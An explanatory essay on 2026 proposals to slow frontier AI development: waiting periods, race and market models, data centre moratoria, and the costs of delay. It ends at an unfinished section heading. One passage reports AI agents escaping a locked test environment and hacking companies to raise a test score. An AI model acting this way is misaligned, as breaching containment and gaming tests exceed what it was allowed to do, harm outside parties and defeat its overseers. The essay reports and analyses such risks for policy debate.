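# Slowing AI development: how one policy is argued to serve both safety and competition

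## The proposals and the two goals they are said to serve

Slowing AI development means making the most capable AI systems arrive later than they otherwise would. Proposals to do so go back at least to 2023, but in 2026 they gained support inside the companies building these systems. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing down in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for the slowdown itself in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours.

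Supporters claim that slowing AI development would serve both safety and competition. Developers, outside testers and governments would have more time to find and fix the faults of one model before a stronger one arrives. Supporters also argue that companies that fear their rivals have a reason to skimp on precautions, and that a common limit would let them compete on something better than speed. Some critics accept much of the safety case but argue that a rule that slows everybody may burden small firms and newcomers most, and so protect the companies already in the lead.

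A slowdown is any measure that delays the most capable systems, from a two-week wait to a ban. A pause is a slowdown in which specified development work stops completely for a time. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Amodei uses the word "pacing", which he insists does not mean halting the training of models.

### What "safety" covers

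Amodei names three kinds of risk in the September essay: loss of control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers never gave it, and that they cannot readily stop it. OpenAI revealed a small case in July 2026. Its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

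The safety tests that Amodei wants required by law would cover only some of the risks he lists. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes mandatory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. For job loss, it proposes separate remedies, including wage insurance, tax incentives to discourage layoffs and, if the losses prove large and lasting, income support. It also warns that companies as well as governments could use AI to seize power, and calls for checks on both.

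In this dispute, "safety" mostly means protection against loss of control and misuse. A slowdown might also reduce two other harms, job loss and the concentration of power in a few companies. That claim needs a separate argument, because testing for biological weapons risks, for example, does not directly help people who have lost their jobs.

### Four ways to slow down

A company can slow down alone without anyone's permission, but its rivals remain free to carry on. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. It also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan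 to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report, gives these details. It notes that 14 days is well short of the 60 to 90 that Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, recommends for everyone, and takes the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and from the race. Amodei writes that even if most companies operate safely, a single one that does not can endanger everybody (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

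Companies can also agree to slow down together. They would first have to agree on what counts as slow, which is hard. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists several candidates: a limit on what models can do, a limit on computing power, or a rule on how a company divides its resources between developing new systems and serving current ones. The companies would then need a way to check on each other. The leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no real enforcement two months later. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raises the problem that a firmer pact might be illegal, since antitrust law forbids rivals from making some agreements that restrain competition.

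A law removes the need for every company to consent. It can require tests before release, a wait between stages of development, or official approval. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project shortly after the July statement, suggests making companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave less for building new models. It also suggests letting companies use a model in AI research only if its training ended some months earlier, perhaps nine. The group presents both ideas as tentative. Any such law would bind only the companies within its reach.

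Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows before Chinese projects pull ahead, which is the case for an international limit. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that a purely domestic slowdown would therefore be far too short, because reducing the risk to a very low level takes many years and the American lead is nowhere near that long. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. China's first response to the September proposals gives little encouragement, since its foreign ministry dismissed them as "fearmongering". Singer suspects that geopolitics explains much of that reaction, and that Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

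### Three meanings of "competition"

People use the word "competition" for three different things in these arguments, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Market competition is rivalry between firms for customers, with room for new firms to enter. It usually brings lower prices and better products, and antitrust law exists to protect it. The AI race is a rivalry in which each developer moves faster, or spends less on safety, because it fears being overtaken. Axios likens the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

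Rivalry between states is about military and economic power. In the June essay, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. States that see the stakes this way will closely examine how a slowdown would affect their position. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

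One measure can reduce both the race to release models and market competition. Suppose two companies sell AI coding assistants of about equal quality. Each tests a new model for only one week, because it expects to lose customers if the other releases first. If they agree to test for eight weeks, neither loses customers to the other by being careful, so the race slows. But customers wait seven weeks longer for every improvement, and neither company has to cut its price to keep people who might have left for a newer model. If a law extends the eight weeks to everybody, a start-up with one product must pay its staff for seven more weeks before it earns anything. A foreign developer outside the agreement gains up to seven weeks on all of them. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the extra testing reveals.

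Amodei hopes to avoid the bargain by changing what companies compete for. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers and rivals copy them. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies take more interest in the practice after a few such messages. He admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that a company that takes the lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example draws others into a race on safety and a race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at the same time, which is a poor trade if the best current safety practice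 is still inadequate. The recruitment story is also Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and it gives little evidence about practices that cost a rival real money.

### The waiting-period proposal

Amodei's demands grew over six months. Until 2026 Anthropic had mainly supported transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In June Amodei argued that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules like those in aviation. A qualified third party would test every AI model above a set level of computing power, and the government could block a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risk in the four areas. The plan included protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Its purpose was to check models, and any delay would have been a side effect.

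In September, Amodei made delay the aim, giving two reasons: the incident with OpenAI's agents, and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the essay, he asks every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. He also asks companies in democratic countries to set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, he asks democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian states, above all China, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators.

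The second part, of 30 November, turns the plan into an outline for legislation. Stanton gives the fullest account of its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test and audit frontier models. The government could block training and internal use as well as release.
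- All frontier developers would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. Amodei suggests a waiting period as one way to do this.
- The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

For the last of these, Amodei would block models that reach a given level of capability without matching gains in safety and security. He had also considered a cap on computing power for research, but prefers a rule that rewards companies for making models safer, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh adds that the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complied would remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes. Against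 China, Amodei relies on tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centres and the theft of models. He still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

The waiting period is the most concrete item on the list. At present, a company can use a new model to help develop the next one as soon as the new model's training ends, by having it write code and run experiments. If the new model does this work better than the previous one did, the next model arrives sooner and may do the work better still. Under the waiting-period proposal, the company could not use the new model this way for the first 60 to 90 days and would have to rely on the previous one. The wait applies only to research, so customers might use the new model before the company's own researchers could, unless the testing rules delayed its release.

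Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give the only available estimate of how long the proposal would delay superintelligence. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, they found that a 60-day wait would postpone it by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Such forecasts rest on many uncertain assumptions, but this explanation does not depend much on the exact numbers. In September Amodei had spoken of gaining "even an extra year or two". If the estimate is roughly right, most of that time would have to come from the tests and capability thresholds, the parts of the plan that give officials the most discretion.

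The whole plan can be read as a safeguard against a race, because a rule that binds every frontier developer lets each of them be careful without falling behind the others. It can also be read as a barrier that protects the leading developers, because they can meet its demands more easily than the firms trying to catch up.

Critics who hold the second view often speak of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are steered to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, used the phrase to describe the November plan, objecting that large labs can absorb its costs but start-ups cannot. Critics can make this charge without alleging bad faith. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but still describes the September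 plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic".

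## How slower development would affect several harms at once

The harm an AI system does depends partly on how prepared society is for it. A model that finds flaws in software is less dangerous if programmers have already fixed them, and automation hurts workers less if they have had time to train for other jobs. When AI improves faster than people can fix software, pass laws or change occupations, the gap between what AI can do and what society can handle widens in all these areas at once. Supporters of a slowdown conclude that it would narrow the gap in all of them.

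The argument applies only to harms that grow with AI's abilities, and it is strongest where better AI doesn't speed up protection against them. A legislature, for example, needs months to pass a law however good the latest model is. The argument is weaker where programmers use AI to repair software, because slower AI development would also slow their repairs. In both cases, the extra time helps only if people use it to put protections in place.

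### How fast the gap grows

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of AI's progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. AI usually works several times faster than the expert. METR updated its measurements in November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, crediting the news site The Information, that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

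If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) in T months. Suppose a legislature takes 12 months to pass a law designed for the models available at the start. At today's pace, the horizon grows about 10-fold in that time, from one week of human work to ten. At half the pace, with a doubling every 7.2 months, it grows about 3.2-fold, to just over three weeks. The law is out of date in both cases, but rules written for one-week tasks are more likely to suit three-week tasks than ten-week ones.

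Half of today's pace is close to the pace METR estimated until recently. *METR Time Horizons* gives that earlier estimate as a doubling time of 7 months, or growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

The legislature could get the same benefit by working twice as fast. If it passed the law in 6 months while AI developed at today's pace, the horizon would also grow 3.2-fold, because only the ratio of T to D matters. The case for slowing AI therefore rests partly on a judgement that slowing a handful of companies is easier than speeding up legislatures, courts and schools.

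Unlike a lower speed, a single delay reduces growth only while it lasts. If all development stopped for four months of the legislature's year and then resumed at the old pace, the horizon would grow about 4.7-fold that year and 10-fold the next. The waiting-period proposal falls between the two, because the wait recurs with every model but does not stop research.

The doubling time is the most reliable part of this calculation. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths, and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent error would put yearly growth between 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since one plausible kind of error would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

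It is harder to know what a 10-fold increase means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 10-fold increases. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the projected length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, the gap in everyday work is smaller and growing more slowly than the chart suggests, which would make a slowdown less urgent for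 harms that depend on that work, such as job loss.

### One pause for many problems

The online essay *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* applies the same reasoning to problems that would remain even if researchers solved alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. These problems include misuse, permanent mass unemployment, coups carried out with AI, and the mistreatment of animals or of AI systems themselves. The essay argues that any one of them could ruin the future, so solving one achieves little if the others remain, and that a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence would give people more time to work on all of them.

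*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one reply, which is that every problem except alignment can wait. On this view, people can ask an aligned superintelligence to solve the remaining problems, and preparing for them will have been pointless if superintelligence is misaligned.

The essay's author answers with a dilemma. If the superintelligence has fixed values, any moral mistake in them is permanent. If it lets its controllers change its goals, a property researchers call corrigibility, the first people to control it could use it to seize power. A commenter suggested building a system that refuses to help with power grabs but accepts changes that many parties have approved through a legitimate process. The author replied that nobody knows how to build one, and that a small error in the fixed part could last forever.

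This exchange gives a good reason to work on misuse and the concentration of power before superintelligence arrives, but that work could take decades, so a delay of 60 to 90 days would hardly help. The author concedes that a global pause may be unachievable, and expects only that it would be easier than solving every problem quickly without one. Advocates of slowing AI often add that their colleagues apply a double standard by making huge efforts to overcome huge technical obstacles while treating political obstacles as insurmountable. Governments have held back other valuable technologies, including nuclear power and genetically modified crops, over safety or ethical concerns.

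### Five harms and the slowdowns that would reach them

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, and could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if nobody took extra precautions. With practical precautions, five stayed above that level: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. These are close to the harms that supporters of a slowdown cite. The percentages reflect what worries experts more reliably than they predict what will happen, because they are averages of opinion and because a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths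 or a financial loss of more than $100 billion.

**Loss of control** becomes more likely when developers have little time to find a model's faults before using it to help develop the next one. A fault that testers missed can then spread to its successor. The cycle seems to be getting shorter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this properly. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to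 interpret much of that evidence. The proposed waiting period would give developers more time to look for faults, enough for a test that takes eight weeks but not for one that takes six months.

**Misuse** depends on who gets a dangerous ability first. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in hospital software, and hospitals need ten weeks to install a repair. If everybody gets the model on the same day, attackers have up to ten weeks to exploit the flaw, but if security staff get it eight weeks early, attackers have up to two. A delay in which nobody uses the model would not help the hospitals, because they would not know what to repair. Biological weapons are a harder case, since vaccines and treatments take much longer to produce than software updates. For both dangers, the useful slowdown comes before release. This timing is essential for open-weight models, which anyone can download and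 run, because no later rule can recall the copies.

The harm from **job loss** can depend as much on how fast jobs disappear as on how many do. In a hypothetical town, AI will eventually replace 1,200 call-centre workers, and other employers can hire 300 of them a year. If the jobs disappear evenly over two years, 600 people are out of work at the end of the second year, and the last of them finds a job two years later. If the jobs disappear evenly over four years, other employers can hire people as they leave. Slowing the training of new models would spread out the losses only if the call centres needed a better model to replace the workers. If today's models can already do the work, the speed depends on how quickly managers adopt them, and only limiting adoption or helping the workers would make a difference.

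Fast progress could also lead to a **concentration of power**. A company or government with far better AI than anyone else might do with a few people what used to require the cooperation of thousands, and courts, legislatures and rivals would have little time to respond. A slowdown could make this worse if it delayed public release but let the company keep using the model internally, because insiders would be the only ones with the model for longer. The waiting-period proposal would reduce this danger because it restricts the company's own researchers, not its customers.

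**Energy demand** from data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, may raise electricity prices for everybody on the same grid, because companies can order a data centre faster than utilities can build the power stations and lines to supply it. Delaying a model's use in research would save hardly any electricity, because the company could use the same chips to serve customers. The AI Futures Project's idea of reserving 70 percent of computing power for outside customers would likewise change what the chips are used for, but they would keep running.

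| Harm | Slowdown that would reach it most directly | Likely effect of the 60-to-90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Limits on using new models in AI research | Direct: testers get time before the model helps build another |
| Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Tests before release; early access for defenders | Small: customers may already have the model |
| Job loss | Later release or slower adoption | Small: future models arrive slightly later |
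| Concentration of power | Limits on exclusive internal use | Moderate: the company cannot turn a new model into a bigger lead at once |
| Energy demand | Limits on building data centres | Close to none |

Some harms come from products already in use. Saeri and colleagues mention privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate real people's faces or voices. Even an immediate stop to all training would leave the software behind these harms in place. People might even use that software more, if companies that could no longer build new models put more effort into selling their current ones.

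### Halting new data centres

Supporters of a ban on building AI data centres cite more harms than supporters of any other proposal. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced bills for a national moratorium. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) describes a press conference on 17 November at which Democratic members of the House and two newly elected colleagues called on Congress to pass the moratorium. Representative Chellie Pingree complained of higher costs, a strained grid, and dirtier air and water. Jim McGovern, the most senior Democrat on the committee that controls the House's agenda, accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI".

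The bill has better prospects than it had in the summer, because the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. But unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Another obstacle is that President Trump's administration wants more data centres.

New York State already has a data center moratorium. In early December, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that a stricter bill was on its way to the governor, with support from environmental groups and many residents of the state's rural north and west.

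A national moratorium on new data centres would slow AI development gradually and only partly, by limiting how much computing power companies could add. Existing data centres would keep running, their owners could replace old chips with faster ones, and companies could build abroad. The moratorium would also favour companies that already own large data centres. Its effect on electricity use would be much more certain, because it would prevent new data centres from adding to demand.

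The condition for ending the moratorium does not address the complaints about electricity. Under the bill, construction could resume once Congress had passed legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". If Congress passed a strict law on testing models for biological weapons risks, and everybody agreed that it met this condition, construction would resume with the grid as strained as before. The ban would continue even if utilities solved the grid problem before Congress passed such a law. The moratorium would also be expensive. In *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) writes that Sanders accepts the risk of a recession and blames technology companies for ignoring the consequences of their plans.

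### One instrument, several targets

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described the general form of this problem in the 1950s. A government that wants to reach several independent targets generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments. With two targets and one instrument, there are two equations but only one unknown, so usually no setting of the instrument meets both targets.

Suppose testers need 3 months to examine each new model and utilities need 36 months to expand the grid. A 3-month halt to all AI development and construction would give testers enough time, but utilities would need another 33 months. Extending the halt to 36 months would give both enough time, but everyone would wait 33 months longer than the tests require. A 3-month testing period, combined with a rule that data centres must pay for their own power supply, could protect people from both harms with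 much less waiting.

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that Tinbergen's rule is about hitting targets exactly, whereas they want only to reduce several harms. The harms also share a cause, the speed of development, so they are not fully independent. A slowdown may therefore be worthwhile for its combined effect even if it solves none of them completely. This is a fair answer to the claim that one measure cannot serve several aims, but it does not show that a slowdown is the most efficient way to serve each of them.

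There is probably a cheaper way to address electricity prices. The House passed a bill in 2026 to protect households from the energy costs of data centres. CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* reports that Senator Martin Heinrich blocked it because it did not go far enough, and proposed an alternative. A narrow measure can evidently stall as easily as a broad one, but it costs far less than halting construction across the country. Job loss also has dedicated remedies, such as the wage insurance that Amodei proposed in June. Loss of control has no comparable remedy, because nobody has a reliable method for making very capable systems safe, and lack of time to look for one is a large part of the problem. Loss of control is therefore a much stronger reason to slow development than electricity prices, which add little to the case.

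### What delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that people are already dying of things that AI might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he notes that about 170,000 people die every day and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the risk of death grows every month.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, people alive today have on average about 40 more years to live. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody at once, building it raises life expectancy whenever

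(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of about 33 percent.

Most supporters of a slowdown want to delay advanced AI rather than never launch it, so Bostrom's second model matters more here. In it, safety research gradually lowers the risk of catastrophe while people continue to die of ordinary causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths. When the initial risk is low, Bostrom finds it best to launch at once or after a couple of months. At higher risks the best delay is usually a few years, and it reaches ten or more only when the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. An early launch is also favoured if safety research is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or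 very slow, because waiting achieves little.

The same reasoning applies to the proposed waiting period. If a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 126 days, as Gould and Bostock estimate, about 21 million people, or roughly 0.26 percent of the world's population, will die during the delay. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the wait would benefit people alive today if it lowered the chance of universal death by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Bostrom's model assumes a higher death rate, since it gives people 40 more years on average, and would put this threshold closer to 0.9 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much a 60-day wait would reduce the risk, but if the risk is as high as 10 percent, the wait would need to remove only a small fraction of it.

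Superintelligence would also not start saving 170,000 people a day immediately. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses medicine as an example of how other obstacles limit AI's effects. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years and would remain the main source of delay. If so, a four-month delay to AI would cause fewer deaths than multiplying 170,000 by the number of days suggests. However, Kapoor and colleagues also want faster trials, and the more successful such reforms are, the more deaths each month of delay would cause.

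In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He says in a note to the online version that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising the risk to humanity's survival, and that any overall judgement would have to consider other important factors. Including future generations could change the answer completely, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay would only postpone some benefits to them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even very long delays can be justified if they make extinction less likely.

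Bostrom's preferred timing also involves a slowdown. In many of the cases he models, he would move quickly until developers can build human-level AI, then pause briefly before full deployment. Researchers could then spend the extra time studying the dangerous system itself, whereas the waiting-period proposal would spread it over every model along the way. But somebody would have to recognise the right moment and stop, just when the reward for continuing was greatest. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

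### Building defences instead

Kapoor and colleagues also have a broader objection. They accept that AI will transform society, but expect people and organisations to set the pace, because both change slowly. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues complain that some of the industry's harshest critics share its executives' belief that AI's capabilities alone determine its effects, and that these critics therefore concentrate on slowing capabilities down. They would rather reform institutions and build resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and failures. For instance, hospitals that can keep treating patients after a cyberattack are safer whichever AI model the attackers used.

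Unlike a slowdown, resilience also protects people from existing models and from developers who ignore the rules. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They also doubt that AI is close to running its own research, because expert reviewers rejected AI agents' papers in their first test of open-ended work. If they are right, the waiting period would interrupt a process that is less advanced than the policy's supporters fear.

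Rules against particular harms are also appealing because they don't require anyone to decide how fast AI as a whole should develop, and they don't restrict useful products. For example, a bank can check a caller's identity more carefully, and a laboratory that sells DNA can screen its orders for dangerous sequences.

These measures and a slowdown can complement each other. Improving institutions shortens T in the arithmetic above and slowing AI lengthens D, so a society that did some of both would need less of each. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time to shape AI's effects. They object when keeping things as they are becomes the goal, and they mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

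Slow institutions protect people from some harms more than others. An employer has to reorganise its work before AI can replace many of its staff, which gives workers some time even if nobody slows AI down. A criminal with a capable model doesn't have to reorganise first, and neither does a developer that uses a new model in its own research, where a serious fault could do harm before any customer has adopted the product.

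## What competition does to safety, and what a slowdown does to competition

A developer that wants to use a new model in its own research must decide how long to check it first, and its rivals keep working during the checks. Amodei warned in September that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and make AI's risks worse. An economist might expect the opposite, since a firm with rivals loses customers when its product fails. Mathematical models support both views, and their results differ largely because they make different assumptions about who bears the losses from a failure.

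### A race in which caution loses

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would cause no disaster. The team with the highest value of c − s wins.

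Precautions therefore always reduce a team's chance of winning. Differences in skill usually decide the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a weaker team can easily win by taking fewer precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, runs from 0 to 1. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

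Each of the n teams picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. The result depends on what the teams know, although s can never exceed 1:

- If they know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e).
- If everybody's capability is public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. This is as careful as the leader can be without tempting the runner-up to cut its own precautions and overtake.

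These formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 4 and e is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more knowledge both raise the risk here, which is the paper's general conclusion, but there are exceptions. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 56 percent when two teams each know only their own capability, and publishing both capabilities lowers it to 42 percent. An extra team can also reduce the risk slightly when enmity is very low, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and so can take more precautions.

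The model supports a common rule. If a law forces every team up to the same higher safety level, s no longer affects who wins. The most capable team still wins, and the risk falls. No team would raise its safety level alone. Axios reports that the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the same problem among the labs.

### A market in which caution pays

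Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a different kind of rivalry, in which one provider sells access to an AI model to several firms that compete for customers. The firms might be travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the reputational damage or the penalty.

The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on making the model safer. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, and finally how much to sell. Their profits are:

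Provider = access fees − running costs − its own safety spending

Firm = sales − production costs − accident costs − access fee − its own safety spending

Accident costs appear only in the firms' profits. Safety training reduces them, so a firm's cost per unit sold is

a + b/N^β,

where N is the amount of useful safety training data from the provider and the firm together. The number b measures how costly the avoidable accidents are, β measures how quickly more data prevents them, and a covers everything else. If the firms' own spending determines the level of safety, each one aims for

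N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

where λ is the price of data and A measures how much profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises.

Competition affects safety by raising A. A firm with frequent accidents has higher costs and loses sales to its rivals. Firms maximising their joint profit would ignore sales that moved from one of them to another, so A would be smaller. When β is 1 and the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), five competing firms aim for 53 percent more safety than would maximise their joint profit, and two competing firms aim for 15 percent more.

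Adding competitors doesn't always make products safer. With the same numbers, going from two firms to five cuts the safety level each firm aims for by about 17 percent, because each sells less and has less profit to protect. The provider's incentive to invest in safety grows, however, since its work helps every firm that uses the model. With enough firms, the provider may do all the safety work itself, and total safety rises again.

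The provider may still spend too little on safety. If it charges a subscription and has the same bargaining power as its customers, it gets half the benefit of its safety work but pays the whole cost.

### Who bears the cost of failure

In Tsoy's model, an unsafe firm pays for its own accidents and loses customers to its rivals. In the race model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, so no rival profits, and the teams ignore the loss to everyone outside the race. Safety lowers costs for a travel agency in Tsoy's model but reduces a team's chance of winning the race.

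Tsoy finds that moving existing legal liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability usually increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. It is essential that somebody in the supply chain pays for accidents, but a catastrophe could easily cost more than any company is worth. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model.

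The two models also describe competition at different levels, with travel agencies competing to use AI and the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* competing to build it. A company like Anthropic is in both positions, because it sells to businesses that want a reliable product and races other developers to train the next model. Competition could therefore make its chatbot politer and more accurate but also lead it to shorten its tests for loss of control. The waiting-period proposal concerns research inside the company, where customers can't see or reward its precautions.

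Amodei's "race to the top" would work only if caution helped developers compete with one another, as he says it helps them recruit. But he also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. Those sacrifices fit the race model better, because they show that caution has often put the company at a commercial disadvantage.

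### How far behind the followers are

The effect of a slowdown on rivals depends first on how close they are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Only a closed model's developer can run or modify it. Raschka measured the gap as the time open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

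Other measurements give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. This difference may arise because developers tune their models to questions they have seen. If the private tests are the better guide, a follower that seems three months behind may need much longer to catch up.

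### If only the leaders wait

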